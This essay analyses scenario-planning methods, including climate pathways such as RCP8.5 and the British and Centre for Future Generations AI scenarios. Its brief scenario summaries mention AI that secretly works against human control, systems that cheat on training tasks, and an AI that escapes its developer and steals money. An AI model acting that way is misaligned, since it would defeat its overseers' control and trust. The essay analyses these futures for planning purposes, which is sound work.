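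Even a method that reliably widens people's ranges would not always improve them. Suppose forecasting errors follow a bell curve and somebody's 90 percent range is half as wide as it should be, so that it contains the truth only about 59 percent of the time. Doubling its width corrects the error, but tripling it raises the figure to nearly 99 percent, and the resort may then pay to prepare for winters that hardly ever come. Researchers can tell whether widening has corrected the ranges or made them too wide only by comparing them with later events. In the 2025 wording experiment, "surprising" produced wider house price ranges than "plausible", but that result does not show whether the wider ranges were better.

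### Rare disasters and the cost of preparing for them

The case for including rare disasters is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how scenarios affect people's thinking. An outcome's contribution to an average is its probability multiplied by its size, so an unlikely outcome can outweigh all the others if it is bad enough.

Suppose the resort can build a hotel beside a lake or on a ridge. In ordinary futures the lakeside hotel is worth 40 and the ridge hotel 30. But a glacier above the lake could collapse and flood the shore, causing a loss of 2,000, including the harm to guests. If the chance of a collapse is 1 percent, the lakeside hotel has an expected value of 0.99 × 40 − 0.01 × 2,000, or 19.6. The ridge hotel, at 30, is much better, but planners whose scenarios left out the flood would choose the lake.

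The two sites are equally good when the chance of a flood is about 0.5 percent, so people who put it at 1 percent and 5 percent would make the same choice. But the choice depends on whether the chance is 1 percent or 0.2 percent, which is the distinction people find hardest to make when an event is rare. Goodwin and Wright (2010) examined expert judgment, statistical forecasting, Delphi and prediction markets in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, and found fundamental weaknesses in all of them. They thought scenario planning had problems too. The only remedies they saw were to protect the organisation against bad events while leaving it free to profit from good ones, or to create conditions in which people challenge their own thinking.

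Protection costs money, and the list of possible disasters has no end. If the resort bought protection against every large loss, however unlikely, thirty purchases at a cost of 1 each would use up the ridge hotel's entire value. Writers on crisis management advise organisations to prepare for an assortment of crises that demand different responses. The resort might choose a flood, a theft of guests' data and an outbreak of food poisoning, because preparing for one does little to prepare it for the others. Wright and Goodwin object that these writers offer no systematic way to rank crises and don't weigh the cost of preparing against the benefit.

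Wright and Goodwin consider it unrealistic to prepare for every possible scenario, and recommend flexibility, diversification and insurability instead. A cash reserve, for example, would help the resort after a flood, a pandemic or a disaster that nobody has named. This is the best reply to the cost objection, since one measure protects against many dangers. They take the idea rather far when they suggest that an airline should see itself as being in the business of face-to-face communication, so that it would also gain from a boom in video calls. An airline has billions invested in aircraft and may have no talent for software. Flexibility also costs money, and the resort's plan to switch between skiing and hiking was a flexible one.

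Multiplying probability by loss is also useful only up to a point. If planners count every possible loss, however improbable, whoever imagines the biggest catastrophe will decide the plan. Van Vuuren and colleagues avoid this by requiring every climate scenario to have a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring". They don't give a figure for negligible, so a resort would have to choose its own.

Managers may not act even when they know a disaster is possible. Bazerman and Watkins, whom Wright and Goodwin cite, describe "predictable surprises", where leaders had the information they needed but did nothing. The cost of acting was immediate, the benefit was vague, and they would have received no credit for averting the disaster. Wright and Goodwin ask whether airlines would have paid for armoured cockpit doors before the attacks of 11 September 2001. A scenario about a hijacking would have shown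 why the doors mattered, but the airlines would still have had to pay for them.

### Contrast and vivid detail

Extremes also make differences easier to detect, and climate modelling shows why. A model gives slightly different weather each time it runs, so researchers run it repeatedly to separate the effect of emissions from this random variation. The number of runs they need is proportional to

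( *variation between runs* ÷ *difference between scenarios* )²

so halving the difference between two scenarios means running each of them four times as often. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect the low-emission scenarios to need relatively large numbers of runs for this reason. *The role of internal variability in global climate projections of extreme events* (2022) notes that many large collections of runs cover only the highest scenario, which in most cases gives a larger signal, especially for extreme temperatures.

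Using a high-emissions scenario also affects how much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between models. In the same study, this disagreement grew faster than random variation as the signal increased. The researchers therefore expected a lower scenario to have less total uncertainty, with random variation making up a larger share of it. A resort that saw only the results for the highest scenario might decide to wait for better models, even though much of its uncertainty under lower emissions would come from random variation in the weather.

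Contrast also helps managers, who are more likely to remember a winter without skiing than one with a week less snow. A striking name can keep a future in discussion for years, as happened with the Mont Fleur scenarios. But the details that make a story memorable may also make it seem more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term "simulation heuristic" for people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily they can imagine it, which is one reason they overrate causal chains. Wright and Goodwin add that participants can strengthen their existing beliefs by writing a story based on them.

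Critics say vivid stories make unlikely futures seem likely, which is nearly the same effect that Schoemaker thought would correct overconfidence. An advocate can't claim that these stories usefully stretch people's ranges and also deny that they have this effect. But the experiments that failed to find Schoemaker's effect also count against the critics' claim that writing scenarios makes their outcomes seem more probable. Vividness may have a large effect in some settings and little in others, and workshop organizers have no easy way to tell which applies to them.

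Wright and Goodwin suggest that several stories with different causes can counteract overconfidence in any one of them. This helps keep planners from favoring one story over another, but it doesn't keep them from overestimating the chance of all the stories together. Suppose a very warm winter and a very cold one each have a 10 percent chance, and planners who read equally vivid stories about both come to give each a 25 percent chance. They favor neither extreme, but they now give everything in between a 50 percent chance instead of 80 percent.

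They could also write in more general terms. Wright and Goodwin prefer a scenario about more efficient car engines to one about the invention of a hydrogen engine, because the general version includes the specific one and gives people less detail to imagine. The general version is also duller, so the resort could keep the vivid story for discussion and use a plain description, such as "2 to 4 weeks of snow", when judging how likely it is.

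### How RCP8.5 became a forecast

In climate research, many people came to treat an extreme scenario, RCP8.5, as the expected one. It is the highest of four greenhouse gas pathways that the IPCC began to use in its fifth assessment report, and its emissions rise throughout the century. The 8.5 is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that the Earth would be absorbing by 2100 compared with 1750. A later version, SSP5-8.5, reaches the same level through the Fossil-Fuelled Development pathway.

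Researchers and journalists often called the RCP 8.5 emissions scenario "business as usual". In *Should the RCP 8.5 Emissions Scenario Represent "Business as Usual"?* (2021), the Canadian research centre PCIC takes the phrase to mean the future under current policies, without significant further action to cut emissions. The phrase sounds like a prediction, although governments seldom keep the same policies for eighty years.

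In *Emissions*, a comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked people to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, arguing that more realistic baselines would make for better policy. A ski resort that took RCP8.5, the worst case, as its forecast might sell lifts it could have used for another thirty years. A government that did the same might undervalue its existing climate policies because they would seem to have achieved nothing.

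That August, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy replied in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) that the scenario was still useful for measuring physical risk, especially over the next few decades. Cumulative carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had come within 1 percent of the RCP8.5 total. Their research centre, Woodwell Climate, also described RCP8.5 as the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. Defenders of the scenario added that climate models leave out some ways warming makes soils and plants release more carbon, so lower human emissions could still lead to high concentrations.

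The match with past totals is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose two emissions pathways start at 100 units a year, one growing by 2 percent a year and the other by 1 percent. After fifteen years, their totals differ by only about 7 percent, but in the ninety-sixth year the first emits two and a half times as much as the second. A running total also lets an overestimate in one year cancel an underestimate in another. When critics applied the same test to the newer set of scenarios, two mid-range scenarios fitted near-term emissions much better than SSP5-8.5 did.

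The two sides were partly answering different questions. A scenario can be a reasonable guide to the risks of 2050 but a bad forecast for 2100, because by 2050 the pathways have had less time to separate and much of the warming comes from gases already in the air. Hausfather and Peters had the better argument about the end of the century, when RCP8.5 differs most from the alternatives.

The newest climate scenarios support the case against implausible extremes. Van Vuuren and colleagues call the emissions of SSP5-8.5 implausible, citing the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. Their replacement, High, has emissions "as high as plausible". In it, governments abandon climate policies, clean technology stops getting cheaper, and by 2100 the world emits about a third more than it does today. Even this scenario involves burning considerably more coal,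 oil and gas than companies could profitably extract at present prices, though less than geologists think exists.

The designers state that High is not business as usual and that nobody should use it as the no-policy baseline for the other scenarios. A separate Medium scenario keeps 2025 policies in place, so people who want to know where current policies lead do not have to use an extreme, though the designers warn that Medium is not the most likely future either. Adding Medium is sensible, since readers of a set without a middle may be tempted to adopt one of the extremes as their forecast. But users may now look only at Medium and ignore the extremes, the same problem that made planners give up sets with a best, worst and middle case.

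Extreme warming is still possible in the scenarios even though their highest emissions have been lowered. The designers expect the scenarios to produce about 1.5 to almost 3.5°C of warming by 2100, but IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from a consortium of modellers, adds that uncertainties in the climate system could still take warming past 4°C. A resort could test its plans against very high temperatures by combining the High scenario with a climate that responds strongly to emissions, without assuming an implausible amount of coal.

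### Counting scenarios as if they were equally likely

When scenarios are presented without probabilities, readers may assume that they are all equally likely, even if the authors didn't intend this. Readers would then give each of four scenarios a 25 percent chance, but in the earlier example of driverless trucks, the four combinations of legal permission and purchases by large hauliers had chances of 45, 35, 15 and 5 percent.

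Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, show that estimating a probability by counting scenarios is arbitrary. They list 20 ways the world could fail to get transformative AI by 2043 and 2 ways it could succeed. Counting them equally gives a 2/22, or 9 percent, chance of success. They point out that somebody could just as well have listed 2 failures and 20 successes, which would give 20/22, or 91 percent. A writer can get almost any probability, without any new facts about AI, by dividing one kind of outcome into more stories.

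Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare assigning probabilities to the future to rolling a die with 20 faces and an unknown weighting. Someone asked for the chance of rolling a 20 could say 50 percent, because it either happens or doesn't, or 5 percent, because it is one face of twenty. Most people prefer 5 percent because a die's faces are natural units to count, but the future has no such units. Yet Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that transformative AI by 2043 is unlikely partly because many more paths lead to failure than to success, which relies on the same kind of counting. Their other arguments, about cost, hardware and politics, have to support the conclusion without this one.

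Researchers can make the same mistake in a calculation. Climate scientists often measure "scenario uncertainty" by the spread of results across scenarios. If one scenario gives 1.5°C of warming and another gives 4.5°C, the standard deviation is 1.5°C. Adding two more at 2.5 and 3.5°C reduces it to about 1.1°C, although nobody has learned anything about future emissions. *The role of internal variability in global climate projections of extreme events* acknowledges this effect. Its four scenarios were not chosen for their likelihood, and two were at the fringes of what was likely. It says that adding scenarios from the middle would probably make the uncertainty look smaller.

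### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

Publishing a probability with each scenario could prevent both mistakes, but the first difficulty is deciding what the probability refers to. Wright and Goodwin observe that a detailed scenario has an infinitesimal chance of coming true exactly as written. The resort's 8-week scenario can have a useful probability only if it stands for a range, such as 5 to 11 weeks, and all the scenarios' ranges together cover every possible winter. Scenarios from a two-by-two matrix seldom have such boundaries.

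One way to estimate the probability of a scenario is to multiply the chances of each step in the story, but this can go badly wrong. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recall that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had imagined six stages, each with a 50 percent chance, which gives 1.6 percent overall. But a candidate who has survived five stages has probably shown enough strength to have a better than 50 percent chance in the sixth. If the chances were 50, 70, 80, 90, 90 and 90 percent, the product would be about 20 percent. Dividing a story into steps can therefore make a future seem too unlikely, although a vivid story can also make it seem too likely.

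Another approach is to run a computer model many times with different inputs, as *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019) did with a simple model of the economy and its emissions. Only a small fraction of the runs exceeded the total emissions of SSP5-8.5, and the study recommended two lower scenarios, SSP3-7.0 and SSP4-6.0, as better baselines. This estimate is more informative than calling SSP5-8.5 a worst case, but it assumed a baseline level of climate policy and left out technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air. It was also soon out of date. By September 2026, *GCMagicc v1* (2026), which describes a fast substitute for large climate models, listed SSP3-7.0 among the scenarios that current policies had made rather implausible.

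Van Vuuren and colleagues decided not to assign probabilities to their new set of scenarios. They say that estimating them takes methodological choices and subjective judgments that the research community does not widely share. A probability can also become wrong when the people who read it can affect the outcome. Wright and Goodwin give the example of an election forecast that turns out wrong because it changes how people vote. Likewise, governments told that high emissions were very unlikely might relax the policies that had made them unlikely. Modellers can partly avoid this by giving probabilities that assume a particular policy, as long as readers remember the assumption.

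Shell's planners left out probabilities because people lost interest in unlikely scenarios. But a set of scenarios still reflects judgments of likelihood when it gives no numbers. Van Vuuren and colleagues had to judge likelihood to decide that SSP5-8.5 was implausible, and they expect people to consider the scenarios at the edges of the set less likely than those inside it. They leave further judgments to later research. They could reasonably have printed a rough order of likelihood beside the scenarios, since many users will never read the design paper. This would discourage people from treating High as a forecast or treating all seven scenarios as equally likely, and it wouldn't require agreement on exact figures.

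Planners facing a particular decision can often work out how likely an extreme would have to be to change their choice. The resort's managers don't have to agree on the chance that the glacier will collapse, because one hotel site is better below about 0.5 percent and the other is better above it. They can ask a glaciologist whether the chance is clearly above or below that figure. If the glaciologist can't tell, the managers still know that building on the ridge gives up 10 in ordinary futures to avoid a possible loss of 2,000, and they can decide whether to accept that trade.

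## Combining many uncertainties without contradiction

The cattle farmers in the earlier example had four uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, but their matrix had room for only two of the uncertainties. They left out shoppers' willingness to eat cultivated meat and the wages of slaughterhouse workers. Planners who want to keep such uncertainties have to give up the matrix. Each new uncertainty with two outcomes then doubles the number of combinations, so two uncertainties give 4, five give 32 and nine give 512. Some of these combinations contradict themselves, and no team could write a story for each of the rest.

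### Judging pairs of states

Morphological analysis, which the Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, has planners judge pairs of states rather than whole futures. They list the factors and the possible states of each, then ask whether each pair of states from different factors could hold at once. If they decide that two states can't go together, they cross out every combination that contains both.

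The farmers' four factors give 16 combinations and 24 pairs of states. Suppose they reject two pairs. Cheap cultivated mince can't occur with unwilling shoppers, because companies would not build the large tanks that lower the price if nobody wanted the product. Cheap mince also can't occur with high wages for slaughterhouse workers, because slaughterhouses would be laying people off. Each rejected pair appears in four combinations, and two combinations contain both pairs, so the farmers remove six combinations and keep ten.

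The number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of combinations:

| Factors | Combinations | Pairs of states to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 factors with 2 states each | 4 | 4 |
| 5 factors with 2 states each | 32 | 40 |
| 9 factors with 2 states each | 512 | 144 |
| 6 factors with 5 states each | 15,625 | 375 |

If every factor has two states, five factors give 40 pairs of states but only 32 combinations, so judging pairs doesn't reduce the number of judgements. But a pair is easier to judge than a whole future, and a colleague who disagrees can point to the exact pair. With nine factors, judging pairs also saves most of the work, because there are 144 pairs and 512 combinations. Rejecting a single pair removes a quarter of all combinations, or 128 out of 512.

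Checking states in pairs can miss a contradiction among three. A government can usually manage any two of cutting taxes, raising spending and paying off debt, but seldom all three. For nine factors with two states each, judging every trio of states would take 672 decisions, so reading all 512 full combinations would be quicker. Planners can instead read only the combinations that pass the pair check.

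The number of surviving combinations that share an outcome also isn't a measure of how likely that outcome is. Eight of the farmers' ten surviving combinations have expensive cultivated mince, but only because both rejected pairs involved cheap mince.

### Cross-impact balance

A yes-or-no test treats an unusual but possible pair of states the same as a natural one. Cross-impact balance, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, scores how strongly each state favours or hinders another, typically from −3 to +3. Unlike Gordon and Helmer's cross-impact analysis, it doesn't need probabilities.

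To test a combination, analysts add up the scores that each state receives from the states of the other factors. The combination is consistent if no factor has another state with a higher total than the one chosen. In Steak Nights, for example, cultivated mince is cheap, shoppers eat it and there is no charge on cattle. The farmers might score the influences on the charge like this:

| State in Steak Nights | Effect on "no charge" | Effect on "€300 charge" |
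|---|---|---|
| Cultivated mince is cheap | −2 | +2 |
| Shoppers are willing to eat it | −1 | +1 |
| Total | −3 | +3 |

The other two states favour a charge, so Steak Nights fails. If the farmers add their own political influence as a factor and score it +3 for no charge and −3 for a charge, both totals become zero and the charge no longer rules out the scenario. The result depends on which influences people remember to include.

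The scores give more information than a simple veto, but they take more work because analysts must score each pair of factors in both directions. The effect of mince prices on the charge, for example, differs from the effect of the charge on mince prices. Nine factors with two states each need 288 scores. The method also favours futures whose parts reinforce one another, so it can reject useful mixed ones such as Steak Nights.

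### The British scenarios of 2023

The British government used morphological analysis to develop AI scenarios in 2023. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the team worked quickly, with help from more than 70 experts, to have material ready for the AI Safety Summit that November. The team grouped 27 detailed uncertainties into five factors: how capable AI becomes, who controls access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it and how well countries cooperate.

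Each factor had two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For capability, one extreme was gradual improvement in systems that only respond to requests, and the other was AI that improves itself and sets its own goals. The team tested every outcome against every other and removed combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which cut the 32 combinations to 13. Experts then voted to help choose five of the 13 that were diverse and interesting. The team waited until after that choice to restore outcomes between the extremes and write the stories.

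In the scores below, 5 means very capable, open to all, very safe, widely used or highly cooperative.

| 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

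The Government Office for Science also recorded which outcomes the experts thought fitted together best. They matched high capability with controlled access, poor safety and weak cooperation, and they matched low capability with open access and poor safety. Four of the five scenarios conflict with at least one of these judgements. AI Disappoints, for example, combines low capability with controlled access and good safety. The team was right not to use the judgements as a filter, because that would have removed most of the scenarios.

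But no scenario goes against the experts' view that cooperation would be weak if AI were capable, because capable AI could set off an arms race. The three scenarios with the most capable AI score 1 or 2 for cooperation, and the scenario with the least capable AI has the highest score, a 3.

The team left out pleasant futures because most of its experts thought a good outcome would require new action by the British government. The scenarios assumed no such action so that officials could test policies against them. This explains only part of the gap, because countries could cooperate closely over very capable AI and still face mass unemployment, or a few licensed companies with enormous power.

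The vote may also have contributed, because people who vote for the most interesting scenarios don't necessarily consider what the winners cover together. Researchers can check that coverage with formal measures of spread.

### What the 2026 revision changed

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, updates the set for a world in which AI has become much more capable and geopolitics has shifted. The office kept the main uncertainties but rearranged them after reviewers' comments, and it rewrote the endpoints to allow for recent progress.

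It separated job displacement from adoption, because the old factor had mixed how widely people use AI with what AI does to their jobs. It also moved shortages of chips and data from the access factor to capability. The old access factor had paired open models with plentiful chips and data, though Unpredictable Advanced AI had already departed from that pairing by giving open access a score of 5 in a world short of chips.

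The six factors, each scored from 1 to 5, allow 15,625 combinations. The office seems to have started from its old scenarios instead of searching all the combinations, since four of the five new scenarios rework earlier ones.

| 2026 scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
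| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Progress slows in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but in Open Frontier, cheap models that anyone can download spread both business opportunities and cyberattacks. AI is equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, but people stay involved in most work in Augmented Growth, while in Transformation Economy companies replace them and unemployment reaches recession levels. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks and secretly works against human control, while the United States and China race each other.

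One change corrected a contradiction in the 2023 set. AI Disrupts the Workforce scored only 3 for use, although job losses on that scale would require many firms to adopt AI. Its successor, Transformation Economy, therefore scores 5 for adoption. The pair check could not easily have caught this in 2023 because use and job losses belonged to the same factor. AI Disappoints became Slow Burn, and its adoption score fell from 2 to 1 to show the lowest level the office considered plausible by 2030. Wild West became Open Frontier, and its capability score fell from 3 to 1 so that it would represent a slowdown.

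A new scenario, Augmented Growth, gave the set a better balance of opportunities and risks. It replaced Unpredictable Advanced AI, whose themes went into Take-Off along with those of Knife's Edge. Merging the two made Take-Off easier to understand but made the set less varied. In the 2023 scenarios, the most capable AI could be open or tightly controlled, and fairly safe or very unsafe. In the 2026 scenarios, it appears only in a world with restricted access, the worst security, the worst cooperation and the most job losses.

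An official whose policy fails in Take-Off therefore can't tell which of these conditions caused the failure. A plan to retrain workers might fail because AI can do nearly every job, or because the money has gone to an arms race. A second scenario with the same AI capability but strong cooperation would help distinguish these explanations. It would also let officials test plans that depend on cooperation, such as training inspectors for an international agreement on the most powerful systems.

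The Government Office for Science gives no reason to think this combination is impossible. It expects very capable AI to encourage an arms race, but says it could also lead to cooperation. In the Augmented Growth scenario, dangerous incidents lead allies, including the Five Eyes countries, to agree on safety standards. Britain is one of the Five Eyes, so this seems to conflict with the rule that the scenarios contain no British policy.

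The set also has no scenario that combines capable AI with low adoption. Every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. The office acknowledges that law, culture or restricted access could keep adoption low even if AI became very capable, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs.

This gap matters to organisations that are slow to change. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only the last three scenarios in the table, whose adoption scores are 4, 5 and 4. It redefined adoption as how deeply the health system uses AI and whether it becomes dependent on particular suppliers. But a health service might also want to know what happens if highly capable AI exists and hospitals hardly use it.

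Any five scenarios will leave out most combinations. Each contains 15 pairs of scores, so five can contain at most 75 of the 375 possible pairs. The scores are also only rough labels for the stories. Slow Burn, for example, scores 3 for access in its own description but 2 in the annex that explains the changes. A table of the scores is still useful for finding gaps, because readers can quickly see which conditions always appear together.

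### Nine factors about advanced AI

The Centre for Future Generations kept more factors and published its rules for removing combinations, so outsiders can check its reasoning. In a project from August 2024 to April 2025, its team chose 25 factors for their decision relevance, meaning that a change in any of them could alter major choices about investment, international agreements or safety research. It then cut the list to 9 by also testing for causal independence, meaning that each factor should add variation of its own and be neither too early nor too late in the chain of causes.

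The team dropped a Chinese move against Taiwan as too early in the causal chain, because it would matter through its effects on chip supplies and the rivalry with America. It dropped job losses as too late, because they depend largely on how well AI can work alone. The British scenarios give a reason to doubt the second decision, since two of them, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, have the same AI capability but very different job losses. An employment ministry would therefore need job losses as a separate factor.

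The team defined each of the nine factors so that the answer would be yes or no:

| Factor | What counts as yes |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI reliably does well-defined mental tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paid jobs |
| Automated AI research | AI could make AI research and development at least three times faster |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
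| Scalable alignment | A known method reliably gives AI its developer's goals, even when people can no longer judge its work |
| Narrow American lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations |
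| US–China race | Both governments have launched huge projects to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI |
| Safety agreement | At least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, make a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful or dangerous models |

These definitions are much easier to check against events than a score of 3 for cooperation. They also let us test the four published exclusion rules, which together leave 210 of the 512 combinations if applied literally.

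### Checking the exclusion rules

One rule removes futures with neither automated AI research nor scalable alignment. The team's reason is that alignment matters less if AI does not become very capable. That would justify ignoring whether alignment is solved in futures without automated research, but the rule keeps only those in which it is solved. The rule would exclude the world of 2025, when the team was writing. It would also exclude Plateau, a finished scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, in which progress stalls and companies still struggle with systems that cheat on their training tasks.

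Another rule removes futures that have both a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead, unless there is a safety agreement. This makes sense if the front-runner is American, since no company can be a year ahead of everyone and less than a year ahead of China. But if a Chinese developer is a year ahead, the best American developer is behind, which also satisfies "less than a year ahead", so the rule removes a future in which China leads. The Centre for Future Generations also explains the narrow lead as an American lead of at least a year, the opposite of its own definition. On that reading, the two states are compatible.

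The rule on open-weight models appears to be backwards. The team wanted to drop futures in which such models are powerful but cause no large-scale misuse, which it considered plausible but less useful to policymakers. The published rule instead drops futures with powerful open models *without* adequate guardrails, which the team meant to keep. Reversing the rule would still leave 210 combinations, but 70 of them would be different. The guardrails factor is also a poor measure of this kind of misuse, because its definition covers closed models and biological design tools.

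The last rule excludes a US–China race without automated AI research, because governments would probably not make AI a security priority without the rapid gains that automation brings. But governments can start a race because they expect those gains. This seems to happen in the team's own Arms Race scenario, where both governments begin large projects in 2026, after an American model finds unknown flaws in widely used software, but AI agents don't dramatically speed up research until late 2027.

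The rules also tilt the set towards fast progress. They raise the share of combinations with automated AI research from half to 80% (168 of the remaining 210).

Some of these problems may be mistakes in the write-up, and they probably did less damage than you would expect from the numbers, because most of the selection came later and relied on discussion. The team grouped the surviving combinations into about ten clusters by asking whether changing a factor would alter a story's policy implications. The team says it had no fixed number of clusters in mind, but also says it aimed for no more than ten.

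### Five scenarios with two endings each

Twenty experts from outside industry then commented on the drafts, and the scenarios moved further from the original combinations. The team had assumed an arms race would lead to acute conflict. Some experts thought the powers might settle into a long, wary rivalry instead, so Arms Race now ends in either Hot War or Multipolar World. The team also gave Take-off, the scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself, an additional ending with more developers because of the success of Chinese open-weight models.

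The other three scenarios also have two endings each. Plateau splits in 2027, when a company makes one last attempt to improve AI by training a far larger model. In one ending the attempt disappoints and society has time to adapt. In the other it works, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and hackers remove its safeguards. Big AI, in which a few American companies dominate, ends with either a lively market for AI agents or a standoff between those companies and Europe.

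Branching in this way lets a factor change during the story, whereas a yes-or-no combination keeps it fixed. It also gives readers ten outcomes without ten separate histories to learn, and shows them the event that separates each pair. But the two endings in each pair share their early years, so having both adds little for someone testing a decision that will succeed or fail before the paths divide.

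The Diplomacy scenario fills the largest gap in the British set. An AI system escapes its developer's control and steals money, which pushes governments to cooperate. In the ending called Licensed Utopia, the US, the EU, China and dozens of other countries sign a treaty in 2031, and inspectors monitor the few companies licensed to build the most advanced systems. AI is extremely capable and cooperation is strong, yet unemployment rises in some places and people worry about the licensed companies' power. The treaty comes after the British scenarios end in 2030, but the US and China have already agreed by 2029 to limit the release of their most capable models.

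*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) works with nine factors but presents its scenarios on two axes, the speed of progress and the concentration of development. It says these axes capture the main differences between the scenarios, but acknowledges that they are not precisely defined and that each scenario's position is approximate. The chart is a helpful introduction, but it leaves out the most important difference between Diplomacy and Arms Race, which is whether governments cooperate. Readers who treat the chart as the basis of the scenarios could conclude that cooperation hardly matters.

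### When the filter removes the surprise

Planners write scenarios partly to challenge their own beliefs about how the world works, but they use those same beliefs to decide which combinations are implausible. In the late 1960s, many economists expected high inflation to go with low unemployment. A panel of them might well have rejected the pair "high inflation and high unemployment", which would have eliminated a quarter of their combinations. American inflation reached 11 percent in 1974, and unemployment reached 9 percent in May 1975.

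Judgements about AI can change even faster. In 2023 the British experts thought widespread use fitted best with controlled access, because large companies are good at getting people to adopt technology. They associated open access with low use, since misuse might turn the public against AI. By 2026 the Government Office for Science expected widely accessible open-weight models to increase adoption, though it thought adoption could also be high in a concentrated market. Yet the 2026 scenarios, like those from 2023, still don't include one with fully open access and an adoption score above 3.

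Adding experts helps only if they hold different beliefs. At least two people advised both the Centre for Future Generations and the British revision, so agreement between those projects is weaker evidence than it may seem.

Planners still need a filter, because some combinations are impossible and officials may stop reading if a scenario contradicts itself. But they should write down why they reject each pair, since some reasons are stronger than others. An American company can't be both a year ahead of China and less than a year ahead, so planners can safely remove that pair. The claim that governments won't race without automated research is a theory about how they behave, and it could be wrong. If planners remove a pair because it seems irrelevant to today's decisions, they should reconsider it when those decisions change.

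Planners can also test the filter on the present. If the present fails, as the world of 2025 did under the rule on alignment, at least one rule is wrong. For pairs they rejected because of a theory, they can ask someone who had no part in the decision to write a short history of how both states came about. Shell's planners did something similar when they listed what would have to happen for there to be no oil shock.

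If the history is believable, the planners should restore the pair. If they still disagree, they can test their plan against one of the removed futures. A ministry that expects very capable AI to make cooperation impossible could test its plans against Licensed Utopia. If the plans work there too, the ministry doesn't need to settle the argument. If they fail because it has no inspectors and no say in how the treaty works, it can estimate the cost of a small inspection team and decide whether to spend that much preparing for a future it considers unlikely.

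## Choosing a few scenarios out of many

Planners who have removed every contradictory combination may still have hundreds of futures left, and a computer model can produce thousands more. Managers will read only a handful. The British team of 2023 narrowed its list partly by a vote, but researchers have also tried to define a good small set precisely enough for a computer to find one. An overview by Guivarch describes two approaches to uncertainty. Planners who want diversity choose futures that differ from one another as much as possible, while those who look for vulnerability choose the futures in which a plan fails.

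The two approaches can lead to different scenarios. Suppose an island's electricity company owns a diesel power station and does not know how many households will have solar panels and electric cars by 2045. Its planners have sketched five futures but have time to develop only three.

| Future | Households with panels | Households with electric cars | Point on the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Island | 0% | 0% | (0, 0) |
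| All Electric | 100% | 100% | (1, 1) |
| Cars Only | 0% | 100% | (0, 1) |
| Nearly All | 90% | 90% | (0.9, 0.9) |
| Half and Half | 50% | 50% | (0.5, 0.5) |

### Measuring spread

The five futures are points on a square with sides of length 1, so the planners can measure the straight-line distance between any two. All Electric is 0.14 from Nearly All and 1.41 from Old Island, which is at the opposite corner.

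Under the largest-minimum-distance rule, planners score each possible set by the distance between its two most similar futures, then choose the set with the highest score:

score of *S* = min *d*(*i*, *j*) over all pairs *i*, *j* in *S*

Here *S* is a set of futures and *d*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between futures *i* and *j* in that set. Five futures make ten possible sets of three. The table shows four of these sets, and none of the other six scores above 0.71.

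| Set | Smallest distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Old Island, All Electric, Cars Only | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| Old Island, Nearly All, Cars Only | 0.91 | 1.06 |
| Old Island, All Electric, Half and Half | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Old Island, All Electric, Nearly All | 0.14 | 0.94 |

The rule selects the three corners. The last two rows show why planners look at the smallest distance as well as the average. Both sets have the same average distance, but one contains two nearly identical futures. The averages match because the points lie on a straight line, so moving the middle point along the line shortens one distance by exactly as much as it lengthens another.

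The average can still break ties. If the planners add up the differences along the two axes instead of measuring in a straight line, the top two sets both have a smallest distance of 1, but the three corners have the higher average (1.33 against 1.27). Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016), in *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, use both quantities. Eker and Kwakkel (2018), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, write the measure as:

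diversity = (1 − *w*) × smallest distance + *w* × average distance

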